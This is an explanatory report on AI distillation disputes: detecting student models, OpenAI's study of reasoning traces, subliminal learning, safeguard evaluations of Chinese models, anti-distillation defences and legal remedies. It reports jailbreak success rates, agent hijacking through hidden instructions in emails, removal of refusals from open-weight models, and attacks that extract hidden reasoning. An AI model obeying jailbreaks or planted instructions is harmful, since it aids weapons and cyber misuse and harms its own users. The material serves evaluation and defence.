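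Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial arrangement. Cursor was therefore using a published model openly, and at least one other company already knew about it. The public found out quickly only because Cursor had left a recognisable name in the traffic. If Cursor had chosen a neutral name, outsiders would have needed statistical tests or a statement from one of the companies to identify the model.

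The identifier showed which model a popular product used, which is more than a typical leak shows about the extent of use, but it did not show what programmers asked the model to do. Cursor and its hosting provider could log those requests, but Moonshot and Anthropic would not receive them just because the model was Kimi.

### Downloads and hosting data

Download counts are the easiest figures to find. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, shows how often people have downloaded each model over the past 30 days. These counts are a poor measure of use because they only record requests for certain files on its servers. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. Thirty test machines that download the files again every night would add 900 downloads a month without anyone using the model for real work. The counts also miss copies that people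 get from other websites or share privately, and many modified versions have their own pages with separate counts.

User totals have a similar limitation. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), notes that DeepSeek claims more than 600 million users. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't show what those people use DeepSeek for.

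Hosting companies can see much more of how a model is used. Remler and Hayum write that cloud providers have almost complete access to prompts, account details, network data and patterns of behaviour for the models they host. They are concerned with customers who distil American models, but the same platforms host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so a provider could detect misuse of those too. However, a provider may have promised not to look closely. Amazon guarantees that it does not share customers' prompts or answers with any model's developer, so neither Moonshot nor Anthropic would learn what Amazon's customers ask Kimi.

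Routing services such as OpenRouter, which publishes how much text each model processes, can also reveal broad patterns. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study that sorted a sample of about 0.25% of its traffic by subject. Most use of DeepSeek's models was role-playing and casual conversation. This is rare evidence of what large numbers of people do with a suspected student, and the platform can collect it almost immediately. But it covers only OpenRouter's customers, and anyone with a strong reason to avoid scrutiny can run the weights privately instead. A sample sorted into broad subjects could also easily miss a small number of dangerous users.

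### Whether distillation supplied the ability

Even good evidence that someone used a student does not show where the student's abilities came from. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* notes that Reuters could not verify this. The claimed speed is more than 200 scenarios a second, too fast for a single copy of a language model to write out an analysis of each in turn. The researchers may have run many copies at once, or conventional simulation software may have done most of the assessment. If the software did, the result would reveal little about DeepSeek's own abilities, let alone what it had learned from an American model.

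Remler and Hayum acknowledge that the contribution of distillation is hard to measure. Outsiders lack the materials to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and for a leading model the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which might be because distillation transfers those skills more easily, but Remler and Hayum point out that the companies may equally have chosen to invest in the most commercially useful skills.

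This uncertainty weakens their use of Unit 61716 as an example of the consequences of distillation. Even if the unit used a DeepSeek-based system, they would also need evidence that this version had learned from an American model and would have been less useful otherwise. The DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic dates to July 2026 cannot have contributed to R1, which came out 18 months earlier. Other outputs might have, but many language models can write persuasive posts in Chinese, so GoLaxy could have used another model.

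It is harder to tell where a student model's skills came from when another company trains it further, as Cursor did with Kimi to make Composer 2. Cursor said about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the Kimi base, and the rest into its own training. If Composer 2 writes a good program, the skill may have come from Moonshot's training, from Cursor's, or from another model's answers in either company's data. The identifier in the network traffic showed only that Cursor had started from Kimi.

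## OpenAI's cyber study: passing on skills without safeguards

A developer that cannot monitor how a student model is used has to prevent misuse earlier, while the teacher model's outputs are still on its own computers. To do that, it needs to know which outputs teach a student the most. OpenAI studied this for cyber skills and described the results on November 20, 2026.

### One student taught in two ways

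OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student, a model trained to predict general text but not yet trained on the teacher's work. That work consisted of coding and defensive security tasks, according to OKDiario. One version of the student learned from what an ordinary user sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of software tools. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

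After fine-tuning on these examples, the trace-trained version usually scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained both versions further with reinforcement learning. After that, the trace-trained version did better only at the largest compute budget tested, and the other version did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable specifies that the budget was for inference, the computing power a finished model may use on a task.

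O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a post on a personal blog, leaves out this reversal and reports only that the trace-trained students did better after fine-tuning and light reinforcement learning. OKDiario's account is more specific and less favourable to the idea that traces are always worth more. Neither gives the size of the differences.

A plausible explanation for the reversal is that a student trained on exact traces learns to reason at length. Suppose it needs 30,000 tokens for a hard problem, while the student trained on summaries needs 10,000. If the tester allows only 15,000 tokens, the first student runs out before it answers, even if its method is better. If this is what happened, hiding traces does more to limit students run by people who can pay for a lot of computing, such as a state agency, than students run on a single machine.

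Both versions started from the same model, so the comparison is a reasonable test of what the traces add. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills. But visible content was the baseline, so the comparison does not show how much a student learns from visible content alone. After reinforcement learning, the version that had never seen an exact trace did better at every budget except the largest. A distiller who gets only ordinary answers may therefore still end up with a useful cyber model.

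The comparison also did not test OpenAI's claim that a second model can learn advanced capabilities without inheriting the original's safeguards. That claim was an assumption behind the study. The benchmarks measured whether a student could do a task, not whether it would refuse one. A pretrained model normally has not yet learned to refuse anything, so neither version had refusals to lose.

### Whether refusals pass to a student

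Anthropic made a similar claim in February, that distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards. To test this for refusals, a researcher could train student models on a teacher's answers, leaving out the questions it declines, and see whether the students decline those questions too. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) ran a similar test with political censorship in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*.

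Yu and colleagues trained students on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve their financial reasoning. On 76 pairs of questions, each matching a China-sensitive question with a comparable neutral one, this teacher scored about 45 points more censored on the sensitive questions. The students improved at finance but were no more censored than the American base model without this training.

Like censorship, refusals of dangerous requests appear only on certain questions. If the finding carries over to refusals, a student trained on Claude's answers to coding questions would not acquire Claude's refusals on biology. Saying that a student "loses" the teacher's safeguards is therefore slightly misleading, because the student may never have encountered them.

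However, a model that Yu and colleagues trained on its own outputs reached the same finance score as the one taught by DeepSeek, so the DeepSeek teacher may have contributed little. That would make it less surprising that DeepSeek's censorship did not pass on either. Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, which markets AI to financial firms and benefits if customers trust models made this way.

A student model's response to harmful requests can depend more on what its developer does after distillation than on its teacher. Inkling learned partly from Kimi K2.5's outputs but scored higher than Kimi on Thinking Machines Lab's test of harmful requests. Developers can train a student to refuse such requests, but the worry is that nobody can make the developers of unauthorised students do so.

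### Traits that the training data never mention

A trait can pass to a student model through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment under many more conditions in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

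Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the experimenter trains the student. Their students used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales the correction. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, which is 1/256 as many.

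In one series the teacher had a preference for wolves, which the untrained Qwen student mentioned in 8.9% of its answers. After training, the share was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and mostly disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. At rank 32, removing the system prompt reduced the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 students showed no effect for any of the animals.

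Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour, but their explanation covers only open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

For the disputes over Claude, a shared base model is probably the more important condition. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Claude and Qwen do not share one, so Claude's caution is unlikely to pass to Qwen through unrelated code. The effect is more relevant to a company that distils its own model into a copy of the same base. Such a company cannot assume that removing every visible trace of a bad habit from the training data will stop the student from learning it.

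### Evaluations of the suspected students

Government evaluators have tested several models from the accused companies, but more often for skills than for safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 after its release on July 16, 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers what the model can do in a cyberattack.

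In one test, models had to carry out a long simulated attack on a company's network. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so counting steps understates how far Kimi was behind. The two agencies still judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

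CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, does cover safeguards, and CAISI calls the results mixed. The safeguards did not stop the model from helping to develop working exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models' safeguards did. But the model appeared potentially more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

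For Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, CAISI reported on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber skills and mathematics. Such results help estimate how much damage a student model could do without safeguards, but they do not show whether the model has safeguards.

The evidence on safeguards is strongest for DeepSeek. In CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek models, published in September 2025, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. This is a separate weakness because it usually harms the agent's own user first.

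A later DeepSeek model did no better in an independent test. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to get DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged, which suggests DeepSeek had not fixed a known problem.

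### Why a weak score does not identify the cause

These results fit the claim that distilled models have weak safeguards, but they also fit several other explanations. DeepSeek may have spent little on safety training, or later training for coding may have weakened the refusals it did teach. It may also have judged that refusals annoy customers. Only comparing the same model trained with and without the distilled data could separate these explanations. CAISI instead compared Chinese models with American ones that differ in many other ways. If a tester reaches a closed model through its developer's service, filters outside the model may also raise its score.

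Weak skills are no easier to interpret. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly in cyber tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain many programming examples but few attacks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, but Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced the model.

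The suggestion is reasonable, but American developers may simply have trained harder on security work. By contrast, GLM-5.2, whose developer Anthropic also accuses of distillation, was if anything less far behind in cyber skills than in overall ability. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

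According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic alleges that Zhipu extracted cyber skills from leading American models to develop its next model, GLM-5.3. The US government's evaluators rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If observers treat both Kimi's poor cyber results and GLM's good ones as signs of distillation, they cannot use cyber results to determine whether a model was distilled.

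### Removing refusals from downloaded models

After a developer publishes a student model's weights, other people can train the model further or edit its weights directly until it stops refusing harmful requests, even if it reliably refused them before. They can then share the altered version with people who could not have made it themselves.

The Financial Times reported in May 2026 on tests of open-weight models stripped of their refusals. It said there were over 3,500 such versions, with 13 million downloads in total. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, and people have innocent reasons for wanting a model that refuses less, such as writing violent fiction.

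Whether refusals survive distillation therefore matters less. If Moonshot had copied all of Claude's refusals into an open-weight Kimi model, one person could still have removed them for everyone. American open-weight models have the same weakness. Distillation adds to the problem mainly by making open-weight models more capable, which is why developers try to keep the most useful training data from leaving their systems.

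### Hiding the reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum lists the extraction of reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Anthropic alleged in February that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already finished, and that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

OpenAI tested its defences with six AI models that ran automated attacks and adapted them to the system's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

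The first of these drops is 270-fold, but a distiller would use whichever route works best. The best route succeeded 54.0% of the time before and 0.9% afterwards, a 60-fold drop. Suppose each attempt is independent and the distiller wants 5,000 traces, about as many answers as the Shanghai researchers selected. The distiller would once have needed about 9,300 attempts and would now need about 560,000. Even so, at the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, that many would take under five hours.

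In practice, so many attempts would be easy to notice, and OpenAI could close the accounts. The greater danger is an attack that works every time. An average of 0.9% could mean that every attack rarely works, or that one attack in a hundred works reliably. If one works reliably, a distiller could repeat it until OpenAI noticed. OpenAI also chose six models as the attackers, so people may find methods that those models did not.

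Several defences contributed to the drop. OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning private while still explaining its answers, and added classifiers that check requests and outputs, including data the model sends to other software. The system also ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the hidden reasoning. OpenAI says it is applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

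A trainer can still invent substitute reasoning by having another model write plausible steps between a visible question and its visible answer. Those steps can teach a student more than the answer alone, even if they don't match the steps the teacher actually took.

### Altering the text

A developer can show a version of the reasoning that is less useful for training instead of hiding it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a small model that rewrites the teacher's trace by removing self-talk and reordering the intermediate conclusions. The paper reports that this consistently disrupted distillation while keeping the information a human reader would want.

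The method relies on people being able to understand an argument that gives its conclusion first. A student model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so if a conclusion comes before its supporting steps, the student is trained to state results before working them out. A watermark, by contrast, helps a developer recognise a student later without making the text worse as training data.

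A determined trainer might use another model to put the steps back in a helpful order. The method also leaves final answers and code unchanged, and OpenAI's results suggest that students can learn a good deal from those. A developer could make the answers less useful, but paying customers would also get worse answers. Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers.

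### Blocking, and the 90 to 99% figure

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The methods limit the movement of reasoning between accounts, use a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and act against accounts that keep trying. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic sometimes bans the accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins.

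The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, a cut of 90% to 99%. A 90% cut leaves distillers with ten times as many of these tokens as a 99% cut does. The figure covers only reasoning tokens, while the announcement's summary refers to a reduction of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation". A distiller who switched from collecting reasoning to collecting finished code would extract fewer reasoning tokens while still training on Claude's outputs.

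Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. Let D₀ and D₁ be the detected amounts before and after the new defences, and U₀ and U₁ the undetected amounts. Then

measured cut = 1 − D₁/D₀

actual cut = 1 − (D₁ + U₁)/(D₀ + U₀)

Suppose Anthropic detected 100 units before and 5 afterwards, while another 20 went undetected both times. The measured cut is 95%, but the actual cut is 1 − 25/120, or about 79%. If some distillers responded by hiding better and the undetected amount doubled to 40, the actual cut would fall to about 63%, while the measured cut would stay at 95%. The measured cut could also understate the improvement, because better detection might uncover campaigns that Anthropic had previously missed, which would raise D₁.

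Anthropic may have tried to allow for undetected harvesting, but the announced range does not show how. KultureGeek points out that the figure comes from Anthropic's own platform and does not show whether distillers gave up or moved to other providers. The defences probably still reduced harvesting a lot, since undetected harvesting would have had to rise from 20 units to 115 to cancel out the whole drop in the example.

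### The cost to honest users

Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is less than 0.1% and the system is about as robust as its defences against helping with biological weapons. Even so, if that rate applies to each request, a small company whose coding agents send 1,000 requests a day could have one wrongly blocked every day. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so an innocent customer may pay for a request that got no answer.

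Software developers are affected too. KultureGeek reports that API accounts opened since August 31 cannot change certain earlier parts of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and that some customers had to adapt their software to the new rules. Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. That sacrifice makes its concern more credible, although keeping a competitor from copying Claude may be worth more than the lost sales.

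O'Shei objects more strongly to hidden reasoning. Customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot read but may need in order to see why an autonomous agent did something. O'Shei concedes that written reasoning is not always reliable but argues that it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If the customer sees only a summary, the agent may run longer before anyone stops it.

Hiding the full reasoning from customers has a safety cost, though developers justify it partly on safety grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic can still check the reasoning for warning signs, but they do not know each customer's business, so they might not realise that an agent is about to delete the wrong files. A customer who wants to read every step can run an open-weight model, such as one from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

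## OpenAI and DeepSeek: what terms of use can forbid and enforce

Technical defences can reduce what a distiller collects, but they don't affect a student model that already exists. To stop someone from releasing or selling such a model, the teacher's developer would have to take legal action, most obviously under its terms of use. OpenAI has complained about DeepSeek since January 2025 but does not appear to have sued it.

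### What OpenAI alleged and how DeepSeek responded

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it was reviewing whether DeepSeek had inappropriately distilled OpenAI's models. According to Asia Financial, which carried a Reuters report on the dispute, OpenAI knew of groups in China working to replicate American models this way. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek, according to the online magazine Persuasion. Neither Sacks nor OpenAI published that evidence.

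OpenAI made a more detailed accusation on February 12, 2026, in a letter to the US House committee on competition with China. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences. NDTV also reports that an internal review had connected some accounts to DeepSeek employees, and that distillation had continued despite OpenAI's attempts to block it. The connection to employees would matter most in a lawsuit, because it ties DeepSeek to particular accounts. OpenAI has not published the account records, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the connection is.

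DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg either. Its closest thing to an answer is a 2025 statement that it had not deliberately added synthetic data when training its base model. That statement does not cover the later stages of training, when developers most often use another model's outputs. Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to the same House committee that a DeepSeek paper describes using external data to improve R1. External data can come from many places, so this is far from an admission that DeepSeek used another model's outputs.

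The lack of a lawsuit is typical. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had sued for damages or an injunction. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published the day after Anthropic made its accusations in February, noted that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three companies.

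### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) covers consumers, and a separate May 2025 agreement covers businesses and API users. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* covers its business customers. Google's general terms (2026) apply to anyone who uses its services, and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) adds rules for software developers.

| Terms | Models that customers may not train | Who owns the outputs |
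|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Models that compete with OpenAI | The user |
| OpenAI, businesses | Models that compete with its products and services, with two exceptions | The customer |
| Anthropic, businesses | Competing models, unless Anthropic approves | The customer |
| Google, general | Any machine learning model | Google claims no ownership |
| Google, Gemini API | Models that compete with the service | Google claims no ownership |

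OpenAI and Anthropic do not define "compete" in these documents. Suppose an online shop has a large model sort 50,000 complaints by topic, then trains a small classifier on the results. An exception in OpenAI's business agreement allows this as long as the shop does not distribute or sell the classifier. If the shop sells it, the exception no longer applies, and the parties could argue about whether a complaint sorter competes with OpenAI. Google's general terms forbid the classifier outright, but the Gemini API terms forbid only competing models.

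Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists tools for categorising content among the permitted uses, but it also prohibits using outputs as "training targets for models". A shop that trained its own model on complaints sorted by Claude would be using outputs this way, even if the model only categorised complaints. A cautious customer would have to ask Anthropic whether this is allowed. The ambiguity would not help DeepSeek, because its general-purpose chatbot plainly competes with OpenAI's.

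The restrictions bind only people who accept the terms, and sometimes don't fully cover even them. OpenAI defines "Output" as the response to a customer's own input, and its business agreement says that responses generated for other users are not the customer's Output. An OpenAI customer who trains on a public file of other people's ChatGPT conversations therefore might not be breaking the rule against using Output to build competing models. Anthropic forbids accessing its service to build a competitor, but someone who buys resold transcripts can build one without accessing the service. The seller is at greater risk of breaching the terms, because Anthropic also forbids customers from supporting someone else's attempt.

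Even if nobody sues, terms can influence companies that intend to follow them. Databricks, an American software company, does not use distillation where a model's terms prohibit it, although Naveen Rao, a vice president there, told Reuters that learning from rivals was "par for the course".

### Suing for breach of contract

To win a contract claim, OpenAI would have to prove that DeepSeek accepted its terms and broke them, and that OpenAI lost something as a result. DeepSeek could reply that its employees had opened the accounts privately. If a reseller opened them, OpenAI's contract is with the reseller. Henderson and Lemley point out that the terms do not bind the next person who obtains an output. If a user posts an answer online and a competitor trains on it, the competitor has not agreed to OpenAI's terms by doing so.

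A court might also refuse to enforce the promise. In the United States, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a licence that restricted copying from a telephone directory, although copyright did not protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another rejected a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics because it was in substance a copyright claim. The website did not own the copyright in the lyrics. AI developers are in a similar position because they disclaim ownership of the text they want to control.

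Henderson and Lemley add that competition law and other public policy rules may make clauses that restrict competitors unenforceable. They think this would often be good, since such clauses discourage honest research and give companies something like copyright in text that nobody owns. They acknowledge that it would also leave developers with fewer tools against misuse.

Even a successful claim might recover little. Anthropic's business terms exclude lost profits and limit each party's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Taken literally, these terms protect distillers too, so a company that spent $300,000 on Claude's answers and used them to build a model worth $100 million would owe at most another $300,000. California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but it allowed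 such limits for a pure breach of contract. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to allege fraud too.

OpenAI's business agreement suits this situation better. It has a similar limit but exempts wilful misconduct, and it lets OpenAI seek lost profits from a customer who breaks the rule on competing models. OpenAI would still have to show which sales it lost because of the distilled data, and DeepSeek's model also learned from other sources. Both companies' terms let them seek an injunction instead. A court could order a company to stop querying a model or offering the student model, but it could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

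### Copyright

A copyright claim requires a protected work, an owner and copying. A model's answers usually don't meet the first requirement, because American courts have not recognised copyright in works without a human author, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers. If a customer heavily rewrites an answer, the result may be protected, but the copyright would belong to the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assigned to customers any rights they might have had in the outputs.

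Copyright might protect a developer's source code, but the distiller never receives that code, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. Sokhansanj also rejects patent claims, because training on a model's answers does not by itself copy a patented method. *Protecting Our Edge*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise finds it hard to fit distillation into infringement claims beyond breach of contract.

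### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The claimant must also show that the defendant obtained, used or disclosed it wrongfully. Misrepresentation can count as an improper way to get a secret, so fake identities would help a developer's case, but reverse engineering alone does not count. The developer would have more trouble identifying the secret, because it sells the answers to anyone with an account.

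Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes one theory that avoids this problem. Under this theory, the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together, which the developer spent billions of dollars to create and offers only through controlled access. But a distiller obtains only the model's answers, so a court would have to take the large step of treating similar behaviour as possession of the secret.

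*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers some support. An appeals court held that taking millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not extend to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and allegations that the defendants had copied code. Distillation also differs because nobody can assemble a model's weights from its answers, however many they collect, whereas a database of quotes is finite and can eventually be copied in full.

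Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the trade secret argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In September OpenAI disclosed that people had tried to recover such reasoning in a distillation campaign, and that it had fixed a weakness in how it protected encrypted reasoning. If any of those attempts succeeded, OpenAI has a better trade secret claim than ordinary distillation would give it. The claim would not obviously help against DeepSeek, because OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

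### Computer misuse

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, penalises people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law concerns which information a person may reach, not why they want it. Most distillers use ordinary accounts, and a customer who uses valid access to train a competing model is in a similar position to the officer, even if the terms forbid it.

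The developer may have a stronger legal case once it has banned the customer. Sokhansanj considers this approach more promising because someone who returns with false accounts or another person's credentials is evading a restriction on access. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's details to get protected records from a public state website. OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek disguised its access could therefore matter more than the training itself. OpenAI would need to prove that it had cut off DeepSeek and that DeepSeek came back.

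Henderson and Lemley are less hopeful and expect the Act to offer only limited help. They wrote before the 2026 accusations of large-scale fraud, which may explain part of the difference. A private claimant generally has to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and the Act's definition of loss mostly covers the costs of investigating and repairing damage to computer systems. An AI company could easily spend that much on an investigation, but it probably could not be compensated for sales it lost to a student model.

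### Proof and enforcement across borders

Whichever claim it brought, OpenAI would have to connect the accounts to DeepSeek and show that a particular model was trained on the answers. A statistical test of the model could support the second point but would not show who had collected the answers. Training records would be better evidence. An American court can order a defendant to produce them, but a company in China may refuse or say that Chinese law prevents it from complying.

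China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, although Chinese courts have occasionally enforced American ones. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce because both countries belong to the New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign awards. OpenAI and Anthropic send most contract disputes to arbitration, while Google's general terms send disputes to courts in California. A Chinese court could still refuse to enforce an award if the accused company had never validly agreed to arbitrate, and whether it had agreed depends on who opened the accounts.

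In July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to the Straits Times. Distillation by itself is seldom intellectual property theft under American law, so the offer may cover little. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data, according to a person familiar with the discussions.

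The difficulty of suing foreign companies only partly explains why developers have not sued over distillation. Elon Musk testified at the trial of his case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his American company xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Although Musk admitted this under oath and xAI can be sued in American courts, OpenAI does not appear to have sued it over distillation. OpenAI may have doubted that it would win, or may not have wanted a rival's lawyers to examine its training data. If it lost, its other customers would also learn that its ban on distillation was unenforceable.

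### The objection about AI companies' own training data

AI developers trained their models partly on books, articles and websites without the owners' permission, so critics ask why these companies should be able to stop others from learning from their models. Lichtenberg describes a sceptical public reaction to Anthropic's February accusations, with commentators citing the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and a separate dispute over content scraped from Reddit.

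The developers' main defence of their own training is fair use, an American rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. In June 2025 the judge in the authors' case accepted this defence for training on books, but not for the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded and kept, and the settlement followed. Developers can make a similar distinction about distillation by objecting to how a competitor obtained the answers, through fake accounts and broken promises. That position is consistent, but it concedes that training on the answers may be lawful. Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School told Persuasion that it is an open question whether a model's outputs can be protected at all. Persuasion adds that OpenAI's fair use arguments against The New York Times could weaken a case against DeepSeek.

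The Reddit dispute is a closer parallel because Reddit also relies on terms of use. If Anthropic won by arguing that copyright law overrides those terms, a distiller could use the same argument against Anthropic.

On its help page, Anthropic gives two further reasons for its restrictions. It does not want its infrastructure and investment to support direct competitors, and it says it cannot prevent misuse of models trained on Claude's outputs because it has "no visibility into deployment" of them. The second reason does not depend on how Anthropic obtained its own data. But it applies equally to the small classifiers Anthropic permits, which suggests the rule is mainly about competition, although a classifier can do less harm than a general model.

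### Licences that allow distillation

Some developers let anyone distil their models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and expressly allows people to use R1 to train other models. Anyone who copies the weights has to keep the copyright notice. A student model trained only on R1's answers contains no copy of the weights, so its developer probably doesn't have to include the notice.

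This also weakens OpenAI's control over its own outputs. Suppose R1 did learn from ChatGPT in breach of OpenAI's terms. A company that now distils R1 has DeepSeek's permission and has promised OpenAI nothing about R1's answers. DeepSeek cannot give away OpenAI's rights, but OpenAI's terms do not create a right that extends from ChatGPT's answers to R1's.

Meta attaches more conditions to its Llama models. Its early licences forbade using the models' outputs to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta has allowed this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". DeepSeek published six models distilled from R1 and built two of them on Llama's weights. One of the two is called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which discloses the use of Llama but doesn't begin with the word. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the licence requires people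 to disclose distillation, but would not say whether Meta believed DeepSeek had violated its terms.

DeepSeek's use of Llama was easy to find because DeepSeek announced it. If a company trains a student in a private data centre and gives it another name, Meta may never know. It is also doubtful whether Meta's licence binds someone who receives a student from a third party without agreeing to the licence. Henderson and Lemley argue that an open licence normally depends on copyright in the thing licensed, and a model's weights may be purely functional and therefore unprotected.

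### Students hosted by the provider

A provider can allow distillation and still supervise the student model if it never hands over the weights. In October 2024 OpenAI introduced tools for distilling its larger models into its smaller ones on its own platform. Its May 2025 business agreement makes an exception that lets customers use outputs to fine-tune models on OpenAI's service. OpenAI then both develops the teacher and hosts the student. It can suspend the service, and it may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, although it will see less if the customer has zero data retention.

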